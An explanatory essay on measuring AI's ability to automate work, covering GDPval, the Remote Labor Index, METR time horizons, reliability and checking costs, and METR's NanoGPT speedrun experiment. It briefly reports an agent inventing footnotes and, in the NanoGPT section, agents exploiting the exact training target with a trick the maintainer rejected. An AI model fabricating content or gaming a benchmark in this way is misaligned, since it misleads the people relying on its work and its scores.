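GDPval's requests also usually contain more guidance than a freelance brief. They can include where in the files to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. In one freelance project, for an animated advertisement, the agents received a recorded voiceover and a request for about 60 seconds of video that would build trust in a tree-care company. In an ordinary job, a worker may get no brief at all and have to notice that something needs doing.

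Task length is unlikely to account for much of the gap, even though the freelance projects take about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. On GDPval, the models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the Center found that agents did as well on long freelance projects as on short ones, or slightly better. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The Center's finding is also a reason for caution in applying time horizons outside software, since they measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete.

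Neither sample covers everything a worker does. GDPval leaves out tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge, a company's own software or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that requires dealing with a client or working in a team. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could score 100% on the index and still be worse than people at the work they excluded. Either test could include the bookkeeper's task of matching invoices to payments, but not phoning a customer about a lost receipt.

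An average score of 85% also doesn't mean that AI can do 85% of each job, because an average can hide large differences between jobs. In the original GDPval test, some occupations had low win rates for every model, while in others several models were close to parity.

### Scoring abilities instead of work

A third method is to test the abilities that people use in any job. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on mental tests. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning about new problems, 4 for vision and 0 for storing new long-term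 memories.

This method has the advantage that psychologists drew up the list of abilities before anyone saw how AI performed on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that an AI therefore can't pass by excelling at a favourable selection of abilities. It also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the ability to act autonomously and don't state whether it is enough for an AI to succeed when someone prompts it. Both omissions matter a great deal when judging whether an AI can do a job.

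Adding up the points also makes a serious weakness look small. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because an extreme deficit in one usually impairs a person's overall functioning. Using the geometric mean of the ten scores (multiplying them and taking the tenth root) instead of the ordinary average lowers GPT-5's total from 57 to zero, because it scored zero for memory. Zero seems too harsh for a model that millions of people found useful, but a bookkeeper who forgot every client overnight would soon lose her job, even if she were excellent at mathematics.

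Software can partly make up for such a weakness. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra can keep notes during long programming sessions and search its earlier work, so it can recover some of what it would otherwise forget. This helps with the work whether or not it counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and doesn't directly predict automation. An AI that scores 57 can already do plenty of paid work, but one with a perfect score might still lack the specialised knowledge an accountant needs.

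### Would better benchmarks solve the problem?

In February 2026, Epoch AI concluded that GDPval had failed as an early indicator of automation, citing AI's muted economic effects. It attributed the failure to how benchmarks are built. Developers want tests they can run quickly and often, so they choose tasks with clear boundaries and complete instructions. Good results on such tasks may not carry over to messier work.

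Small economic effects are weak evidence for this on their own. Firms take time to adopt even a system that works, as in the bookkeeper's example, and Patwardhan and colleagues chose to test capability precisely because adoption can lag by years or decades. Epoch AI's own trials are better evidence. One of its writers gave agents three tasks from his job:

- Rebuilding the interactive website for an economic model. The agent made a working site, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model.
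- Writing an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the writer would still rather have started again.
- Copying a finished article to two websites, which takes him about two hours. One agent struggled to copy and paste, and another transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

The writer wanted to use the results but couldn't, even though no regulator or reluctant employer was stopping him. However, he spent only 30 to 60 minutes trying to get good results on each task, and someone better at directing agents might have got better ones. He gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding at the website task by late 2027, the copying task by mid-2028 and the article task by around the end of 2028. He made these forecasts before most of the year's progress, including large improvements in AI's ability to operate a computer.

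One could reply that the fault lies with particular benchmarks and that more realistic ones would fix it. The Remote Labor Index supports this reply. AI had replaced few workers by late 2025, and its score of 2.5% on the index at that time fits this much better than GDPval's 47.6% does. Patwardhan and colleagues plan to make later versions of GDPval more interactive, and developers now report results on harder tests of professional work. On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional workflows in 55 fields, OpenAI's best score rose from 53.6% in July 2026 to 59.3% in September. On AutomationBench, it rose from 18.1% to 41.4% over the same period.

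However, realistic tests are hard to grade. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that inspects the files as a client would, and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. But it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can help track progress, but it was too lenient. It couldn't reliably operate the professional software needed to spot a fake like the bathroom picture. As long as AI judges share the weaknesses of the AI workers they grade, measuring coverage will require many hours of human labour.

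Realistic tests also go out of date. Around 2023, Second Thoughts suggested measuring AI by the share of jobs on freelance websites that it could do, but noted that the score would stay near zero because clients would stop advertising the jobs AI could do. Mazeika and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fixed set of projects, much as Karnofsky's definition used the jobs of 2016. But their score describes the freelance market of roughly 2020 to 2025, so it could rise while people still do plenty of newer kinds of work.

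### The last 5% of a job

Even a perfect measure of coverage would not show what happens to people whose work AI only partly covers. Suppose AI takes over 9.5 of the 10 hours that the bookkeeper spends on each firm's accounts, and she still has to spend the other half hour making the phone calls. She can now serve twenty firms in the time she used to spend on one, but no firm's accounts can be finished without her.

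If AI takes over a share s of the hours and needs no supervision, output per worker can rise by a factor of up to 1/(1 − s). Automating half the hours allows up to twice the output, 90% allows ten times as much and 99% allows a hundred times as much. Most of the gain comes as s approaches 100%, when only the worker's remaining tasks limit output. At 100%, no worker is needed and this limit no longer applies.

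Supervision removes most of AI's speed advantage. On GDPval's 220 graded tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes on average, while GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, making it 90 times faster. But an expert needs 109 minutes to check the result, and then has to do the whole task in the 61% of cases where GPT-5's work isn't good enough. The average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-5.5's success rate of 84.9% and the same times for each step, the speedup would be 2.3 times. Even with an AI that never failed, it would be only 3.6 times if the expert still checked everything. Patwardhan and colleagues expect checking to get quicker with practice, so these speedups are probably somewhat too low.

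Bookkeepers can lose their jobs even when AI automates only part of the work. If AI lets one bookkeeper do the work of twenty and firms want no more bookkeeping than before, the other nineteen have to find other work. If lower prices increase demand twentyfold, all twenty keep their jobs. We can't predict from a coverage score which of these will happen, because it depends on demand.

Researchers also disagree about how long human bottlenecks will last. Epoch AI expects people to keep finding new ones. If AI gets better than its staff at preparing questions for a podcast, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Nobody would have listed that as a separate task beforehand, so forecasts that reduce a job to a few known tasks tend to be too early. Mazeika and colleagues think AI may break this pattern. Calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but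 couldn't do those people's next jobs, whereas an AI that could do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new work too. Their argument is persuasive for an AI that can do all remote work, but an agent that fails on more than half of a sample that already excludes work with clients and colleagues still leaves people much to do.

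## How reliable must AI be before work can be left to it?

Having an expert check everything removes most of AI's speed advantage, as the GDPval figures show. To skip these checks, a firm has to know how often the AI fails, which depends heavily on the length of the task.

### Measuring success against task length

The best-known measurements of this relationship are METR's. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, which METR calculates in three steps:

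1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a falling S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. The probability of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

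The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, however long the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace two hours of an employee's day.

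Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured by March 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. The model's 80% horizon was only a little over one hour, judging by the figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

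The interval is so wide because METR has few long tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% without valid human timings. A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on five public research tasks. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, noted that the original set had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that included the leading models' horizons in 2025.

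The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate of any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those timings could make every horizon estimate too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

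The task set has become too easy to show the limits of newer models. METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on those that required judgement. They designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

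### From 50% to 99%

Few employers would leave work to a system that fails half the time, or even one time in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Anyone who wants a 99% horizon has to calculate it from a theory of how agents fail.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple theory, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however far it has got. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability

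S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. A task of length 2h amounts to two tasks of length h in a row, so the agent succeeds 25% of the time. To find the horizon for a success rate r, set S(t) equal to r and solve for t:

t = h × ln(1/r) / ln 2.

For r = 0.99, ln(1/r) is 0.01005 and ln 2 is 0.693, so the task length t is 0.0145h, or about 1/70 of the 50% horizon h. An agent with a 16-hour horizon could do tasks of only up to about 14 minutes with 99% reliability.

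Gus Hamilton, who reanalysed METR's data, suggested that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. He used a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long machine parts last. It adds one number, κ, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ).

If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is below 1, failures are concentrated near the start, and an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it survives. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and at 0.37 for people. The table uses 0.7.

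| Success rate required | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 5 seconds |

A failure rate that falls as a task goes on makes an agent more likely to succeed at long tasks. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, it completes a 160-hour task about once in 1,000 attempts under Ord's model and about once in 32 under Hamilton's, which makes a large difference to the cost of each success. But because both models give the same 50% success rate at 16 hours, an agent that does better than Ord's model on longer tasks does worse on shorter ones, which are the only tasks where high reliability is possible.

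The choice of model affects forecasts of when people can leave work to AI. If the bookkeeper's ten-hour accounts were like METR's tasks, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would get them right 65% of the time under Ord's model and 61% under Hamilton's. To reach the 96% that the firm needs, the agent would need a horizon of about 170 hours under Ord's model but 570 under Hamilton's. If horizons double every seven months, that would take two years under Ord's model and three under Hamilton's.

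### Which curve fits better?

Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons gives a rough test of whether a model's failure rate is constant over the course of a task. If it is, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives horizons of about 55 and 20 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, a ratio of 2.75. For Opus 4.6 the ratio was about 11, which suggests a failure rate that falls steeply as the task goes on.

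However, METR's method of fitting the curve probably exaggerates the second ratio. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve flattens to fit these failures, which pushes the two horizons apart. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours, a ratio of around four. In METR's tests on held-out tasks, the Weibull curve predicted success about as well as the ordinary logistic curve. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right, but the data aren't sufficient to determine κ.

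The failure rate can also fall without agents getting better as they work. If some tasks suit an agent and others don't, it fails the unsuitable ones early, so the attempts still going after several hours are mostly at suitable tasks. METR's data fit this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If people could tell the three groups apart in advance, they could safely leave a third of these tasks to GPT-5, even though its average success rate was around 50%.

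The failure rate could also rise during a task. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which models that didn't reason before answering made more errors after they had already made some. Qwen3, a model that did reason first, stayed fairly stable over 100 turns.

None of these curves should be read as precise to the minute. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how difficulty for AI rises with task length and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that is 99% reliable on 14-minute tasks may therefore be about as reliable on 25-minute ones.

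### Nines of reliability

Engineers count reliability in *nines*. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine makes failures ten times rarer. Extra nines matter most when a job has many steps that all have to go right. If a job has 20 independent steps, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job correctly 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time.

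Equal gains in the success rate can be worth very different amounts. Suppose a firm pays a person $400 to do a task or $100 to check an AI's attempt at it, and the person has to redo the task whenever the AI fails. Raising the AI's success rate from 40% to 45% avoids one redo in every 20 tasks, which saves an average of $20 per task. Raising it from 95% to nearly 100% avoids about as many redos, but also lets the firm stop paying for checks, so it saves about $120 per task.

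The firm gets the larger saving only if it knows the AI has become that reliable. An AI that succeeds 99% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding about 300 times in a row, so it takes roughly 300 consecutive successes to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 99%. Being equally confident that the rate is above 99.9% takes about 3,000. The bookkeeper's client closes its accounts once a month, so it would need 25 years to collect 300 results. A software company with 300 such clients could get that many in a month if someone checked every set of accounts.

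### The cost of an error and the cost of a check

The bookkeeper's 96% threshold was based on a $10,000 loss whenever the accounts were wrong. A larger loss would raise the threshold, because the AI's lower price would matter less. If a mistake cost only $1,000, an AI that charged $100 would be worth using unchecked at a success rate of 69%. If a mistake cost $1 million, the threshold would be 99%, the bookkeeper's own success rate, because her mistakes would then cost far more than her wages.

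A firm can use an AI it doesn't trust if it checks the AI's work. In the two cases below, a person charges $400 and makes no mistakes, the AI costs $20, and an uncaught error costs $10,000. Checking catches every error, and the person redoes any work that has one.

When checking is cheap, using AI can save money even if it usually fails. A programmer needs a function that converts dates between formats, which a person would write for $400. She already has automatic tests, so checking the AI's code costs $20. Using the AI costs $40, including the check, plus $400 for a person to write the function if the AI fails. This is cheaper on average than starting with the person as long as the AI succeeds more than 10% of the time.

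The more it costs to check an AI's work, the more often the AI must succeed to be worth using. Suppose an analyst needs a market report with dozens of figures, which would cost $400 to produce without AI. Tracing all the figures to their sources costs $300. Using the AI costs $320 including this check, plus another $400 if it fails, so it saves money only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. If the check cost $380 or more, using the AI and checking its work would not save money even if it always succeeded.

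The point at which the firm should stop checking moves the other way. Skipping a check saves the price of the check, but whenever the AI fails, the firm loses $10,000 instead of paying $400 to redo the work. Skipping therefore saves money on average only if the failure rate is below the price of the check divided by $9,600, the difference between those two amounts.

| | Check costs $20 | Check costs $300 |
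|---|---|---|
| Worth using with checks | above 10% | above 80% |
| Worth leaving unchecked | above 99.8% | above 96.9% |

When checking is cheap, firms therefore start using AI early but keep checking its work for a long time. This may be one reason programmers adopted AI agents before most other professions did. When checking is expensive, AI takes longer to become useful, and firms then have a reason to stop checking while it still fails 3% of the time. Real checks also miss some errors, so they are worth less than these figures assume. That raises the success rate at which AI is worth using with checks and lowers the rate at which it is worth leaving unchecked.

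### Has consistency kept up with accuracy?

An average success rate of 70% can describe an agent that always completes the same 70% of tasks, or one that has a 70% chance of completing each task. A firm could learn which tasks to leave to the first agent. The second would complete any given task eight times in a row only 6% of the time.

METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. A claim that AI "can do" these tasks could refer to either number.

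The evidence on whether consistency has improved as fast as average accuracy is mixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which included giving consistent results and coping with small changes in the task. METR's data are more encouraging. Of the curves METR tried, the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every model the same slope, which means that the 80% horizon grows by the same factor as the 50% horizon. But the slope describes averages over many tasks, so it can't show whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks each time.

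Data from AI companies' own work suggest a much larger gap between average and dependable performance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described how AI agents performed in the company's research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models.

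*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the 80% horizon on this work with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times a similar one from Google, so the companies' horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison derives the 26.7 hours from an index of many benchmarks, not a measurement by METR, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

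Even so, these objections would have to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold, and other evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic marking, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR's time horizons are better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how long people can leave it to work alone.

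### Self-driving cars

Cars could drive themselves most of the time decades before they could safely do so without a human ready to take over. In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon University minivan steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2015, Google's car carried a blind man through Austin with nobody else on board. But Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, didn't open a service without safety drivers to the general public until October 2020, in Phoenix.

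The cost of supervision helps explain the delay. A safety driver has to watch the road for the whole journey and costs as much as a taxi driver, so a supervised robotaxi saves nothing. The car has no commercial value as a taxi until it is reliable enough to drive unsupervised, and the required reliability is high because errors can kill people. People in the United States drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, which is almost eight nines of reliability per mile.

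Supervision also worked badly. A test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Watching a machine that hardly ever fails is tedious, so people may check it less carefully as failures become rarer. Removing the driver too early had serious consequences too. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

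Waymo's cars now appear to be much safer than human drivers. By the company's own count, over 96 million driverless miles up to June 2025, they had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than people would have had on the same roads, and 80% fewer with any injury. That is still too few miles to compare death rates. Even a fleet that never killed anyone would need to drive about 240 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human one. Despite their good average, the cars have also made mistakes that most drivers would avoid. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

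## How can the cost of AI work be compared with the cost of human work?

In the bookkeeper's example, she and the AI each had a single price for doing the accounts, so it was easy to see when the AI became cheaper. The comparison is harder for most work, because both people and AI tend to do better with a bigger budget. An AI that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its tenth, and researchers usually find more in a month than in a week. A cost comparison therefore has to specify either how good the result must be or how much money there is to spend.

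### The cost of a correct result

The simplest case is a task with a right answer that the AI can attempt more than once. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success:

v = C/R,

where C is the average cost of one attempt and R is the probability that an attempt is correct. If attempts are independent, an AI needs 1/R of them on average to get one right, so v is the average cost of a correct answer. If R is zero, v is infinite, because no budget will buy the answer.

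Suppose an AI's attempt at a task costs $3 and succeeds half the time. The AI needs two attempts on average, so a correct result costs $6. A person who charges $120 an hour and takes an hour to do the task costs twenty times as much.

But someone has to check which attempts succeeded. The table compares two ways of using the AI when the same person checks its work. The firm can have the AI keep trying until an attempt passes, or it can have the AI try once and pay the person $120 to do the task if that attempt fails. GDPval's speed figures are based on the second approach.

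| Time to check an attempt | Cost of one attempt and its check | Retry until correct | Try once, then use the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (automatic test) | $3 | $6 | $63 |
| 15 minutes | $33 | $66 | $93 |
| 30 minutes | $63 | $126 | $123 |

A 15-minute check reduces the AI's cost advantage from a factor of twenty to less than two. Cheaper AI would hardly help, since even free attempts would only reduce the cost from $66 to $60. Both methods stop saving money when an attempt and its check together cost $60. This is half of what the person charges because the AI succeeds half the time.

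Retrying doesn't help if the AI solves the same half of the tasks every time. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost-of-pass for each problem separately and then choose the cheapest option, which may be a human expert. In this example, half the tasks would cost $3 and half would cost $120, so the average would be $61.50 rather than $6. A firm could only achieve the $61.50 average if it knew in advance which tasks to give to the AI.

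A model that costs little per attempt may still cost a lot per correct answer. Erol and colleagues compared ten models from 2024 and early 2025. When the task was adding two-digit numbers, a correct answer from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much as one from the small model Llama-3.1-8B. But on problems from a hard mathematics competition, with a human expert to fall back on, the average cost was $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison with people is rougher than the comparison between models, because it assumes that experts are nearly always right and estimates their pay from sources such as tutoring rates.

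### When results come in degrees

Some tasks, such as speeding up a piece of software, have no single right answer, and more work might improve the result further. METR's 2026 note on metrics describes such work with two *score curves*. The score an AI agent reaches after spending x dollars is s_A(x), and the score a person reaches for the same money is s_H(x). The spending should include wages or inference and any other costs of the work, such as running experiments.

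In this invented example, a company wants to make a program run faster. A person speeds it up by 1% for every $1,000. An AI agent's gains grow with the square root of its cost, so it makes quick progress at first and then slows down.

| Spending | Person's gain, s_H | Agent's gain, s_A |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| $400 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| $1,600 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| $6,400 | 6.4% | 3.2% |

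METR's note includes three ways to turn these curves into a single number. In the formulas, s_A⁻¹(s) is the amount an agent must spend to reach score s, and s_H⁻¹(s) is the corresponding amount for a person.

**Human-relative cost at a fixed score** is s_H⁻¹(s)/s_A⁻¹(s), the person's cost of reaching a chosen score divided by the agent's. It is the inverse of the cost ratio, so a higher number means the agent is cheaper relative to the person. A gain of 0.4% costs the person $400 and the agent $100, so the human-relative cost is 4. A gain of 3.2% costs them $3,200 and $6,400 respectively, so it is 0.5. Which of them looks cheaper therefore depends on the chosen score. The number is the same at every score only if one curve is a stretched copy of the other along the spending axis, and it doesn't exist if the agent can't reach the chosen score.

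The **expenditure horizon** is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the person, or sup{x : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}. Here it is $1,600. If the two curves have similar slopes where they cross, a small error in either can change the horizon a lot.

**Expenditure saving** is the maximum over x of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x. This is the most money that the company can save by buying the first part of the improvement from the agent. For $400, the agent achieves what would cost $800 from the person, which gives the maximum saving of $400. Beyond that point, another dollar buys more improvement from the person than from the agent. If the company spends $400 on the agent and then $1,200 on the person, it gains about 2%, compared with 1.6% from spending all $1,600 on either one. This assumes that the agent's discoveries don't make the person's remaining work harder.

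The last two measures can fail when AI does better than people at every budget. If the agent improved the program by 1% for every $100, the curves would meet only at zero, so the expenditure horizon would be infinite. The saving would also grow without limit as the company spent more. Only the human-relative cost would still be useful, and it would be 10 at any score. But it can't be calculated for results that no person could achieve at any price, because there is no human cost to compare with.

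All three measures need more of the agent's curve of score against spending than most benchmarks report. The note quotes an account of AlphaCode, an early AI system for competitive programming, which solved almost no problems with one attempt each, but more than 15% with 1,000 attempts and more than 30% with a million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a single score cannot fully characterise what a leading model can do. It also warns that a curve may seem to level off only because the testers limited the agent's time or number of steps. In the paper's tests, newer models improved mainly by completing more tasks, more reliably, and less by doing the same tasks with less computation. This means that the curve rose higher and didn't just shift to the left.

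### METR's NanoGPT experiment

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon and tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants can change the training method but must reach a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The competition suits the measure because progress had been fairly steady and results are easy to verify. It also resembles work that AI companies do, though on a far smaller scale.

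To estimate the human curve, METR asked two prolific contestants how long they had spent on six of their records. They reported about 140 hours for a total improvement of 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate how long every record took, based on the code and related discussions. These estimates were too low for the six records with known times, so METR raised them all by 58%, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

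The true figure could easily be twice as high. Contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one of the two spent roughly another 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR's figure leaves out. Spread over that contestant's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the two reported on average for the six records. METR also left out computing costs, but these matter much less, since the same contestant spent about $3,000 on computing in total, or $170 per record.

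For the agents' curves, METR gave six models one long run each, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend about $10,000 over five days, including 32 chips for its experiments. Because training times vary by chance, an agent that tries hundreds of variations will find some that look faster but aren't. METR therefore repeated every apparent improvement more than 40 times.

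GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The two best were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300. Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% by the time it had spent $3,300, so the rest of its run added only about 0.2%. At METR's rate, a person would have gained another 1% for every additional $2,500.

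Some of these gains were worth less than they seemed. The competition's maintainer would have accepted the changes behind about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. One of the rejected changes stopped training part of the model shortly before the whole model reached the target, a trick that depends on the exact target. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", but admired a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by studying its own training logs. METR's horizons include every gain that held up when repeated, even those the maintainer rejected.

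Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so even free inference would have cut the cost of these runs by at most 30%. METR thinks its agents wasted a lot of money on experiments because they had constant access to all 32 chips. It expects a better setup to reduce costs without changing the horizons dramatically. The agents' curves rose quickly and then became almost flat, and spending less to reach the flat part would not raise it.

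The assumed cost of human work matters much more, as METR found when it recalculated the horizons of the two best models.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Assuming that human work is ten times as expensive makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long. The lowest assumed cost also reverses the order of the two models. The size of the improvement at the crossing point is more stable, at least under the two higher assumptions, which give 1.3% and 1.4% for Opus 4.8. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Opus 4.8 could improve this program by 1% or 2% on its own more strongly than the claim that it beats people on budgets up to $3,300. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the competition, so the agents'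 contribution was small on either measure.

### Why agents win at small budgets and people at large ones

Earlier models showed the same pattern on easier problems. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents and 61 human experts seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and when both had even more time, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

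This seems odd at first. If an agent achieves more than a person for $1,000, a company should be able to run it ten times and achieve more than a person does for $10,000. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this doesn't work. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly. The agent picks faster but can only reach the apples on the lower part of the tree, which hold a share λ of the total. After a company has spent x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples still on the tree is

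λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H),

where r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds those within its reach ten times as fast per dollar as a person does (λ = 0.3, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000). For $1,000, the agent picks 19% of all the apples and the person 10%. For $3,000, the agent picks 29% and the person 26%. For $10,000, the person picks 63% and the agent only 30%, because nothing is left within its reach. The expenditure horizon is about $3,400. Running the agent a second time for $3,000 would add only 1.4% of all the apples.

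The best plan is to pay for the agent first and switch to people when another dollar would buy the same number of apples from either. In the model, this happens when spending on the agent reaches

(1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H)/((1 − λ)r_H)],

which is $1,350 in this example, well before the expenditure horizon. After the switch, people pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as they would have done without the agent. The agent has saved them some work but hasn't made them any faster. A better model, which can reach higher, brings another one-off gain.

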